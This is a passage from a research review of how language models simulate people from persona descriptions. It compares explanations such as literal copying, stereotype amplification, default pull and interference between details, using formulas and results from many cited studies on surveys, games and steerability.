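The responders, who had to accept or reject the €8, showed no consistent trend, accepting 69% of the time at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. In Ferraz and colleagues' analysis of the human data, acceptance falls steeply as selfishness rises, although the paper's introduction describes the opposite pattern. Whichever is right, selfishness clearly affected people's choices, and the models did not reproduce that effect.

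Copying is a simple explanation for the difference between the roles. A proposer told "You prioritize fairness" has practically been told to choose the equal split, but a responder given the same description still has to decide whether to accept €8, because rejecting the offer punishes unfairness but also harms the other player. Ferraz and colleagues prefer the explanation that personality matters less when the payoffs are plain and €8 is obviously more than nothing. They found that the models' written justifications changed with the level even when the responders' choices didn't. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of justifications at level 1 and 9% at level 5.

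To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote new descriptions that spelled out what the trait means for each role. A selfish responder now read that "€8 is better than €0", and a fair one read that unfair treatment calls for a response even at a cost. Across the five models tested, the average correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. The models followed the new descriptions, and all five moved further from the human acceptance rates. This is the study's clearest case of models going wrong by following a description. However, the researchers also added a sentence to the game itself, telling responders that this was their only chance to punish greedy behavior, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

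The steeper drop among the proposers may also reflect the text more than the models. The level 5 description mentions possible satisfaction from other people's suffering, and perhaps few people in the most selfish fifth of the scale are that cruel. A model could act exactly as the described person would and still be more selfish than the group. But literal reading can't explain everything. In a small additional test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered the equal split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. The level 3 text describes someone who balances their own interests with those of others, which hardly implies taking €32 every time.

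### Questions that restate the description

Copying is easiest when the question restates the persona description. If Marta is described as caring about tradition and the next question is whether she is like a woman who cares about tradition, any model that can match two sentences will get it right, so a high score shows very little about how well the model understands people like Marta. Yehudai and colleagues' results may have this problem, because their prompts named the same values that the Portrait Values Questionnaire measures.

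Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how easily models can tell what an item measures. They showed models each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. The items came from two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, two Big Five personality questionnaires, and a set of 520 possible replies to real requests for advice and conversation. Human raters had linked many of these replies to values and traits. The models' average *F*1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the everyday replies.

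To find out whether obvious wording affects the answers, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items from the two longer questionnaires. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured how consistently eight models answered items meant to measure the same thing. The share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24% for personality and from 53% to 43% for values, though the drop for values could be due to chance. So at least part of the consistency in models' personality scores comes from recognizing what the items are about.

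Song and colleagues also gave seven models short demographic personas (male or female, young or old, left-wing or right-wing, with or without a university education) and checked whether the models' values shifted in the same direction as those of real groups in the European Social Survey. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions.

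| | Longer values questionnaire | Everyday replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average over eight personas | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |

On the questionnaire, the personas mostly moved the models in the right direction, but relative to the spread of the ten values in each profile, the shifts were more than three times as large as the real differences between groups. In the everyday replies, the shifts were smaller and didn't follow the human pattern. Left-wing and right-wing people differ from the average in roughly opposite ways, so scores of 0.65 and −0.69 suggest that both personas pushed the model in much the same direction. The same applies to the female and male personas.

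For everyday replies, Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply in a fixed set. This may miss changes that would appear if the models wrote freely. Still, people's questionnaire scores helped predict which of these replies they identified with, so the replies have some connection to values.

This result supports a narrower claim than copying, which is that obvious questions can exaggerate persona effects whether a model copies the text or relies on a stereotype. The personas stated no values, so the models had nothing about tradition or security to copy. They must have applied stereotypes of old or right-wing people when an item made the relevant value obvious. Song and colleagues tested the personas only on the original items. Testing the same personas on the rewritten items would show whether the obvious wording makes the shifts so large.

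### When a literal reading and a stereotype give the same answer

If GPT-5-mini reads that following rules is "very much like me" and then strongly agrees that children should learn obedience, its answer fits two explanations. The model may have copied the description, treating the two statements as nearly the same. Or it may have taken the line as the mark of a traditional, authoritarian person and answered from a stereotype of rule-followers.

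The masking experiment shows that the model's answers depend on the description, but not whether the model copies it or infers a type of person from it. When the researchers deleted the line about rules, they removed both a statement the model could copy and a clue from which it could make that inference.

If a model infers a general type from the persona, its answers on obedience, immigration, religion and trust should all fit that type, and so vary together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which is 15 if the answers to the 15 questions vary independently and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The models answered each question separately, so their lower ratios can't come from matching earlier answers. That favors inference about types, but copying could produce some of the same pattern, because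 answers that follow the same line of the persona will move together. For GPT-5-mini, "equal treatment" is the most important line on income differences, fairness and admitting immigrants.

The right fix also depends on which explanation is correct. If the model copies the description too literally, softer wording such as "following rules matters somewhat more to you than to most people" should bring the answer down from 5 towards 3.8. If it infers that the person is an authoritarian type, softer wording may not be enough, and the writer would have to add that this person's other views don't follow from their respect for rules.

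Testing a persona whose stated values contradict its group's reputation can show whether the model follows the description or a stereotype of the group, but it can't rule out that the model stereotypes people who hold the stated value. To detect that, researchers could change only the persona's line about following rules and compare answers to questions the line doesn't address, such as those on religion and immigration. If only the answer about obedience changed, the model would be applying the line literally. If the other answers also changed, and by more than they differ between real people who do and don't value rules, the model would be stereotyping rule-followers.

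## Explanations that need neither copying nor amplification

In both copying and amplification, a persona instruction has too strong an effect. A detailed persona can also fail to produce the intended answers because its effect is too weak, because the model gives nearly every persona the same answer to a question, or because the details interfere with each other.

### Stopping short of the target

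Suppose a persona moves the model only part of the way from its default answer to the target:

answer = default + *s* × (target − default), with *s* between 0 and 1

The model's default answer for Marta on divorce is 75 and her target is 45, so with *s* = 0.5 the model answers 60. The remaining error is (1 − *s*) times the distance between default and target, so it is largest for the people who differ most from the model. Useful detail should raise *s* and shrink the error. A pull toward the default can therefore explain why personas help less than people hope, but it can explain why a longer persona does worse than a short one only if the extra text lowers *s*.

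Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark that measures how far a prompt can shift a model from its default answers. It covers 32 traits and opinions, each with short statements for and against. The system prompt begins "You abide by the following principles" and lists *k* statements from one side. The researchers then ask the model whether it would make other statements about the same trait.

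The researchers turn the yes-or-no answers into a probability distribution, the model's profile, which describes how often it answers on the positive side. If *p* is the profile without any principles and *pₖ⁺* the profile with *k* positive ones, the steerability index is

*γₖ⁺* = [*W*(*p*, *p̂⁺*) − *W*(*pₖ⁺*, *p̂⁺*)] / *W*(*p̂⁺*, *p̂⁻*)

Here *p̂⁺* and *p̂⁻* are the profiles of a model that always answers on the positive or the negative side. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index for the negative direction is calculated the same way. If a model answers on the conscientious side 70% of the time by default, 90% with a conscientious principle and 20% with a careless one, its indices are about 0.20 upward and 0.50 downward.

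With a single principle, Llama 3 8B's index averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. The other models were mostly lopsided in the same way, and Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer in some directions than in others. But the index divides by the whole scale rather than by the room left on each side of the default, so a default near the positive end limits how high the positive index can go. Llama's averages are consistent with a default anywhere from 56% to 78% of the way up the scale. At 56%, one principle would have moved the answers all the way to the negative end but only halfway to the positive end. At 78%, it would have moved them all the way to the positive end but only 72% of the way to the negative end.

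Adding the two indices avoids this problem because the sum is the distance between the two steered profiles, wherever the default was. With one principle, the sum is 0.78 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.21 for IBM's Granite 7B, whose answers hardly moved. More principles usually moved the answers further, though not always. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark also has no human target, so a model that reached the end of the scale would count as perfectly steerable, although even conscientious people sometimes cut corners.

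### Values that the default answers don't favor

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did use real people's values as the target. They started with a representative American sample who had filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and picked 152 people whose values differed as much as possible. Llama-3.1-8B then advised these people on dilemmas in which two values conflict. As in Weeber and colleagues' study, the persona described the user rather than the speaker.

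A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed 19 narrower versions of Schwartz's values. The researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order of the user's priorities, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They also grouped users by most important value, and the last column gives the two groups whose priorities matched the default advice least.

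| Information in the prompt | All users | Two worst-matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | −0.04, −0.04 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | −0.06, −0.04 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 0.04, 0.17 |
| Values relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 | 0.23, 0.26 |

The match was best for users who cared most about other people's welfare and poorest for those who put self-enhancement (power, status, achievement and wealth) first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that the model is prosocial and cautious by default, which makes priorities that conflict with that default harder to match.

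The default advice does seem to favor prosocial values, but the table gives only mixed evidence of extra resistance to other values. When the prompt named the relevant values, the two worst-matched groups gained 0.27 and 0.30, slightly more than the average gain of 0.24. Their final match was still poorer mainly because they had started with a poorer match, as the formula predicts when *s* is the same for everyone. With all 19 values in the prompt, one of the two groups gained only 0.08, which looks more like resistance.

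Human readers noticed a much smaller change than one might expect from the correlations. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.44 in the default advice and 4.62 in the advice that targeted those values.

### What post-training removes

After training a language model to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and respond in the ways they prefer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether post-training can make a model both more fixed in its default and harder to steer away from it. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and has two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one end or the other.

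At intervals during training, they gave each copy new questions in three forms. One was neutral, one told the model to answer according to a stated principle, and one asked which answer expressed that principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both ends. The results for Llama-3.1 were as follows.

| | Before training | After training | After extra training on recognition |
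|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

By the end of the one-sided training, the model almost always chose the trained side, whatever the instructions. The last column shows results after further training in which the model only had to recognize which answer expressed which view. This restored its ability to follow instructions to take either side while mostly leaving the default in place, so a strong default doesn't necessarily make a model hard to steer. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

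The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the prompt requested the untrained side, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model still argued for that side, but less strongly, which is what a lower *s* would produce.

This experiment compares models before and after deliberately narrow training. Some of the starting models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, had already undergone ordinary post-training, which combines many aims. The effect was also weaker on American political survey questions, where training a model toward very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans lowered its steerability from 46% to 31%.

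*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the released pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In many of its tasks, the model gets examples of one person's answers or judgments and has to predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it improved results more often than it worsened them.

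For individual World Values Survey respondents, accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma and from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen. The tuned models' loss, a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, more than doubled. Their best guesses were nearly as good, but they gave far too little probability to the alternatives. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning creates strong priors that examples can't easily override. They also mention two other possible causes, too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to benchmarks, but test none of the three.

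### The typical answer to each question

A model can also appear to capture a person's views by giving the answers most people give. If most people say that stealing is never justified, a model that gives this answer for everyone will be right about most of them without using the persona. This explanation predicts small errors for ordinary respondents and large ones for unusual respondents, however detailed their personas are.

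Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by removing the average human answer to each question. If *z* is a person's answer, *ẑ* the model's prediction for that person and *z̄* the average human answer to the question, they calculate

de-meaned *R*² = [correlation between (*z* − *z̄*) and (*ẑ* − *z̄*)]²

over all pairs of a person and a question. A model that always predicts the human average gets no credit. They applied this measure to GPT-4.1's existing predictions for 1,728 people and 133 questions, with the temperature set to zero.

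| Persona | Approximate length in tokens | De-meaned *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 120 | 2.19% |
| Psychological summary | 500 | 2.50% |
| Full record of earlier survey answers | 2,100 | 4.44% |

Each added level of detail helped, but even the fullest personas captured very little of the variation between people. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since people don't always repeat their answers. To estimate how much, Ahn and colleagues used another dataset in which people answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the question averages was stable, so noise explains less than half of what the model missed.

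Most of the stable part was specific to a person and a question, like one person's unusual fondness for jazz, rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. The model did much better on ten questions about which policies people supported than on most others, which again suggests that details help when they are relevant to the question.

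In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was slightly more accurate than using the language model. On a 100-point accuracy scale, this baseline scored 76.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 75.8. It isn't a practical alternative, because someone simulating a new survey doesn't have those averages, but it shows that a high accuracy score is weak evidence that a model captures how individuals differ. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier papers that compared simulated and real individuals over several questions, and none reported this baseline.

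GPT-4.1's answers varied too much to fit the term "item-mean surrogate", which suggests a model that gives everybody the typical answer. On the median question, their standard deviation was 0.63 times the human one, so their variance was about 40% of the human variance. At temperature zero, the same prompt nearly always gives the same answer, so most of this variation presumably came from the personas. A conventional regression on the same survey records predicted only 9% of the human variation around the averages, even though it could learn from other people's answers to each question. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have used the personas a good deal, but mostly to make distinctions that don't match differences in real people's answers. This is closer to the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found than to ignoring the description.

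### Details that get in each other's way

One detail in a persona description can weaken the effect of another, as when a fact about Marta's job reduces the effect of a fact about her faith. The resulting errors should depend on which details the writer included. Details can also blur together, so that longer descriptions make different personas more alike. In that case, different people's answers should move closer together.

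In the advice study, Llama's advice matched users better when the prompt named only the relevant values than when it listed all 19. The gap was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 0.35 against 0.21. Competition would explain both results, but the targeted prompt was also shorter and told the model which values to give less weight. The classifier that picked the relevant values also decided which values counted in the score, which probably favored the targeted prompt.

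Irrelevant details can harm a model's performance. *Principled Personas* (2025), the source of the earlier finding about names and favorite colors, reports that using larger models didn't solve the problem. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026), models given more facts about their character used more of them than the other speaker's remark called for, even when the remark had nothing to do with the persona. That result fits competition better than blurring, because the extra details showed up more in the replies.

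The evidence for blurring is weaker. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* explains the shrinking distances between its personas as interference between attributes. It bases this on the finding that prompt length had little effect, but length and layout together changed those distances considerably.

To separate interference from the effect of a longer prompt, an experimenter has to compare additions of the same length but different content. Marta's line about church customs could appear with 60 words about the opening hours of the school kitchen, or with 60 words about her political party and her savings. The line should be the same distance from the question in both versions. Length is the likely cause if both additions weaken the line's effect equally, but the content matters if only the second one does.

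Suchecki and Florès's masking experiment came close to this control. When some lines were masked, the prompt stayed about the same length but GPT-5-mini relied more on the remaining lines, which suggests that the lines had been competing.

Even then, a weaker effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because real people's traits also modify one another. For two details *A* and *B*, the interaction is

*I* = answer(*A* and *B*) − answer(*A*) − answer(*B*) + default

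Suppose Marta's church line alone gives 35, a line about her small town alone gives 65, and both together give 45. With a default of 75, the separate effects add up to a drop of 50 points, but the two lines together lower the answer by only 30, so *I* is 20. The same calculation on survey respondents who have both traits, one of them, or neither shows how much interaction is normal in people. Only an interaction well beyond that is evidence of interference.

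### What an undershoot rules out

One persona is often not enough to tell these explanations apart. A second invented person, Ola, is a 24-year-old student in Warsaw whose target on the divorce question is 85. The model's default is still 75. It predicts 25 for women like Marta, 92 for students like Ola, and 60 as the typical answer among Poles.

| What happens | Marta (target 45) | Ola (target 85) |
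|---|---|---|
| Persona moves the answer halfway from the default | 60 | 80 |
| Everyone gets the typical answer | 60 | 60 |
| Detail amplifies the group expectation | 15 | 97 |
| Detail amplifies the default answer | 90 | 90 |

The table omits interference because its effect depends on the details. Marta's answer is the same in the first two rows, so only Ola's answer can show which of those two explanations is right.

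An answer of 60 for Marta is an undershoot, which counts against simple amplification of the group expectation. The model's expectation for women like her is 25, so if detail strengthened that expectation, her answer should fall below 45. This argument requires measuring the group expectation separately. If the expectation for churchgoing Polish women were 60, the model could undershoot simply because it overestimates how permissive they are. The consistent undershoot that Abels and colleagues found with country names could have this cause.

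The same undershoot can look like amplification if "prior" means the model's default answer. Suppose the group name alone gives 52 for Marta and the detailed persona gives 60. The added detail has moved her answer back toward 75, which could mean that it strengthened the model's prior or only that it weakened the persona's effect, lowering *s* from 0.77 to 0.5. An answer of 90 would show amplification, because a weaker effect can't take the answer past 75. If Marta's answer stays below 75, Ola's is more informative. It should fall from 80 toward 75 if the added detail weakens the persona's effect, and rise if the detail amplifies the default.

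## When the description contradicts what the model expects

Marta's description says that the customs of her church matter to her, and the model already expects churchgoing Polish women to be strict about divorce. Copying the description and amplifying that expectation would both make her answer too strict, so the size of the error doesn't show which one caused it. A description that contradicts the model's expectation can distinguish between the two.

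### An invented example

Suppose a question asks how much people should respect authority, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *d* be the model's default answer, *s* the group expectation, *v* the stated position and *h* the target. (In the last section, *s* stood for the share of the distance to the target that a persona covers.)

If the model copies, its answer *y* lies between the default answer and the stated position:

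*y* = (1 − *w*)*d* + *wv*

The weight *w* is 0 if the text has no effect and 1 if the model follows it completely. If the model amplifies the group expectation, it moves from its default towards the group's expected answer and goes past it:

*y* = *d* + *g*(*s* − *d*), with *g* above 1

The gain *g* compares the persona's effect with the move that would take the model exactly to its group expectation.

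The persona is a retired army officer who believes strongly in respecting authority. The default answer is 40, the model's prior for retired officers is 70, the description implies 80, and real officers who fit it average *h* = 60. With *w* = 0.9, copying gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80 = 76. With *g* = 1.2, amplification gives 40 + 1.2 × 30 = 76. Both miss *h* by 16 points. Any answer between 70 and 80 fits both explanations, given a suitable *w* or *g*. Measuring *h* more precisely wouldn't help distinguish them, because it appears in neither formula.

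The explanations predict different results when the text or the group changes. In the second row of the table, the officer thinks authority deserves respect in some matters but not others. In the third row, an art student holds the strong belief in authority, and the model's prior for an art student is 20.

| Persona | *s* | *v* | Copying | Amplified group expectation | Amplified default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
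| Officer, strong belief | 70 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 35 |
| Officer, moderate belief | 70 | 50 | 49 | 76 | 35 |
| Art student, strong belief | 20 | 80 | 76 | 16 | 35 |

The last column shows a model that amplifies its own default. One way to write this is *y* = 50 + *k*(*d* − 50), which pushes the default further from the middle of the scale. With *k* = 1.5, a default of 40 becomes 35, whatever the group or the text, so the first answer of 76 would rule this out. But if the default were 70, this rule would give 80 and copying would give 79, so we would again have to change the text to tell them apart. Changing the group wouldn't help, because neither rule depends on *s*.

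### When the text changes the expectation

The example assumes that the model's expectation of officers stays at 70 when the text changes. A real model may instead expect less deference from an officer who has doubts about authority than from officers in general.

Suppose the moderate text lowers the expectation from 70 to 55. Amplification then gives 40 + 1.2 × 15 = 58. A model that still expected 70 would also give 58 if its answer were two-thirds copying (49) and one-third amplification (76). An answer between the two predictions can therefore come from a mixture or from amplification of a revised expectation. To distinguish them, a researcher has to measure the expectation again after each change by asking the model how people who fit the whole description would answer. The masking experiment by Suchecki and Florès left a similar ambiguity.

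*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) provides some evidence that descriptions change what models expect. It tested twelve models on 150 personas and measured how often they drew unsupported conclusions about a person. The rate was 44.8% for personas that fitted stereotypes, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for those that defied stereotypes. Most of the difference between the first and last groups came from stereotyped conclusions, which fell from 12.7% to 7.6%. So the models still relied on stereotypes when a person's details contradicted them, but seem to have done so less often.

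### Stances that a group usually rejects

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They gave seven models a stance on an issue, either alone, with a group whose members tend to hold it, or with a group whose members tend to reject it. An example of the last kind is a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such people aren't rare, since 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives in a Pew Research Center survey held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

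The models wrote statements that the persona would agree with, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. Its judgments closely matched those of human annotators. The table shows how often the statements supported the stance in the prompt.

| Topic | Stance alone | With a matching group | With a conflicting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
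| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

A model that only copied the stance would score the same in all three columns, while one that only amplified its group expectation would mostly take the group's usual side in the last column. The results are much closer to copying, since three-quarters of the statements stayed on the requested side even with a conflicting political label. But that label lowered the score by almost 16 points, so the group expectation has some influence. This doesn't show that the models amplify the expectation, because a gain well below 1 could produce the same drop.

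The task may also have caused some of the failures. The models had to write something that the persona would agree with and other people would not. For a liberal who supports military spending, a typical liberal statement on another subject could meet that request, but GPT-4 still had to classify it as for or against military spending. The scores also record only which side a statement supports, so they don't show whether a statement on the right side is too extreme.

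The models' default answers hardly mattered in Liu and colleagues' study. When asked the original survey questions without a persona, the models chose the side they were easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time. In some other studies, models were harder to steer against their defaults. Image models showed a similar pattern in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026). When a model drew a stereotype in all three neutral images, 31.0% of the images meant to show the opposite still showed the stereotype, compared with 2.8% when none of the neutral images did.

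Liu and colleagues also measured how much the statements exaggerated the typical traits of a persona's group. Among statements that supported the requested stance, those from conflicting personas, such as a liberal who supports military spending, exaggerated these traits less than those from matching personas (0.114 against 0.146). This fits the idea that a stance changes what a model expects.

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 was the strongest of them. More recent evidence is less direct. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary prompting makes models give generic answers when a persona holds a view unusual for its group, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because the power grid might become unstable. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.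 With ordinary prompts, however, the generated text scored almost the same for conforming and conflicting personas. The scores were based on shared words and variety of vocabulary, so they could easily miss a change of opinion.

### Agents with assigned value profiles

A persona can also fail to express its stated values in conversation. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,238 simulated people from World Values Survey respondents. Each agent had a biography of about 100 words, a communication style, and a level on each of the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The prompt explained the dimensions and the agent's preferences on each. The agents then discussed topics such as retirement age, water limits for farmers and remote work, usually over several conversations.

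Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the values each agent expressed in the first two conversations. Under the strict rule, an agent counted as faithful only if it clearly leaned towards its assigned side. The lenient rule also accepted balanced views.

| Share of agents | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful under the strict rule | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Faithful under the lenient rule | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |

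Under the strict rule, only 2% to 6% of agents drifted from their first position in later conversations, so most of the unfaithful agents had been unfaithful from the start.

This seems to count against copying, because the agents often didn't express the values stated in the prompt. But many of the failures involved moderate profiles. Agents assigned to one end of a dimension were more likely to express their assigned values than those in the middle, and the largest shift was from a balanced position towards survival values, which put economic and physical security first. The topics may have contributed to this shift, since someone discussing unemployment benefits or crop prices will naturally talk about economic security, whatever their wider values are.

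The ratings are also rough. On a sample of 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as approximate.

A second simulation is more useful for separating the explanations. The researchers removed the demographic details and kept the assigned values. Strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. If the models had simply been copying the values, removing the demographic details should have made no difference. The gains suggest that these details had been pulling GPT-4o and Gemini away from the stated values, as one would expect if the models also answered from what they associate with a person's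 country, religion or job.

The improvement could have other causes, though. The second simulation had 82 agents, which the researchers chose to cover the combinations of values evenly. In the full sample, about a fifth of the agents were moderate on both dimensions, and moderate agents were harder to simulate, so the change of sample could account for part of the improvement. Removing the biographies also made the prompts shorter and left fewer details to compete with the values. An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the biographies and comparing agents whose stated values fit their demographic group with agents whose values don't. If group expectations are the problem, the agents whose values don't fit should do worse.

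An assigned communication style had an even stronger effect. Agents told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of being unfaithful. Atif and colleagues suspect that models told to persuade make whatever argument sounds best, which would be neither copying the stated values nor amplifying a group expectation.

### Playing a poor student

A persona can also contradict what developers have trained a model to do well. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play a middle-school student who is bad at mathematics. They listed four difficulties in the prompt, including careless errors and trouble with mental arithmetic, and told the models to make realistic mistakes. The models then worked through 100 school-level word problems, three times each.

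The default is easy to measure here because it is the model's accuracy without a persona. In the last column, the models could also check whether their first answer suited the student and revise it.

| Model | No persona | Poor student | Poor student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
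| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The paper's introduction says that most models lost less than 5 points, but in the table only three of the seven did. The other four lost between 12 and 29. Most of the models therefore moved away from their default, but some barely did, and o1 didn't at all.

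The results for o1 also show that a model can follow part of a description. It reasoned noticeably differently as a poor student than as a good one, but its final answers were just as accurate. Senthil Kumar and colleagues noticed that models often made a mistake, as instructed, and then corrected it. This fits a literal reading of the prompt, which requires hesitation and errors but doesn't specify how many final answers should be wrong. The study also has no human target, so we can't tell whether 46% is too low for such a student or 79% is too high.

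More detail helped in this case. The researchers first used a single sentence saying that the student was above or below average, and both versions produced identical outputs. Only the longer description, which listed specific difficulties, made a difference. If the default is strong and the short text gives the model little to act on, added detail can raise *w* without amplifying a stereotype.

Adding the student's racial background to the prompt had the opposite effect on Claude and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's accuracy when playing an academically weak student rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%, and Llama's rose from 46% to between 59% and 63%. The increases were about the same for African American, white and Hispanic students. If the models had mainly been answering from stereotypes about each group, the increases should have varied more. The extra text more likely weakened the instruction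 to do badly, which is the kind of interference between details that lowers *w*. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy, however, fell with all three descriptions.

When a persona description contradicts a model's default behavior, the model may hardly follow it, so the study is evidence against the idea that models always follow personas too closely. But the models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and solving a word problem is different from expressing a value.

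### Predicting an answer and acting it out

Applying the amplification formula to real data requires a measure of the group expectation. Wedgwood and colleagues compare a model's answers as a person from a country with its predictions of how such a person would answer, and those predictions can provide this measure. They show the model's expectation of what people in the country would say, and the persona prompt shows how much of that expectation appears in its own answers.

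The table gives the average distance of each kind of answer from the default, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a rough gain.

| Model | Persona | Prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.261 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.209 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.255 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are below 1, so on average the models moved less when they played a person from a country than when they predicted that person's answer. Amplifying the group expectation would require a ratio above 1. In the invented example, a gain of 0.74 would move the officer's answer from 40 to about 62, short of the model's prediction of 70.

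The ratio is approximate because it compares the sizes of two shifts and ignores their directions. A persona could go past the prediction on some questions and fall short on others. Gemini also answered fewer questions when making predictions (79.0%) than when playing the persona (86.1%), so its two averages don't cover exactly the same questions. Every English prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure, which could have drawn some answers in the persona condition back to the default.

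GPT-5.4's and Gemini's predictions were closer to the survey than their persona answers were in all 13 combinations of language and country, and Qwen's were closer in 11. These models evidently contain more information about the countries than their persona answers reflect. Claude's predictions were closer in only 7 of the 13, so its persona answers seem to reflect about as much information as the model contains.

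Acting out an expectation more fully doesn't make answers more accurate if the expectation is wrong. GPT-5.4 predicted most of the differences in religiosity between countries, but it greatly overstated how much Indians trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust in China. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey than its default answers. About 40% of its answers got worse and a quarter improved. If Qwen had acted out its expectations of those countries more fully, it would have made more errors, even with a gain of exactly 1.

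The experiment doesn't test added detail, because the personas named only a country. The gain might rise above 1 when a prompt also gives a person's age, religion and job. Repeating both prompts with longer descriptions would test this by showing whether the ratio grows.

### Turning up the strength of a prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, set the gain themselves. At each step in writing a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Dong and colleagues computed the scores twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a default prompt for a helpful assistant, and enlarged the difference:

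new scores = persona scores + *α* × (persona scores − default scores)

They call *α* the system prompt strength. An equivalent way to write the right-hand side is

default scores + (1 + *α*) × (persona scores − default scores)

This has the same form as the amplification formula, with 1 + *α* in place of *g*, but it amplifies whatever effect the persona prompt has, including any copying, and it works on token scores rather than survey answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to say yes or no by default and says yes 80% of the time with a persona. With *α* = 1, it would say yes 94% of the time, and with *α* = 2, 98%.

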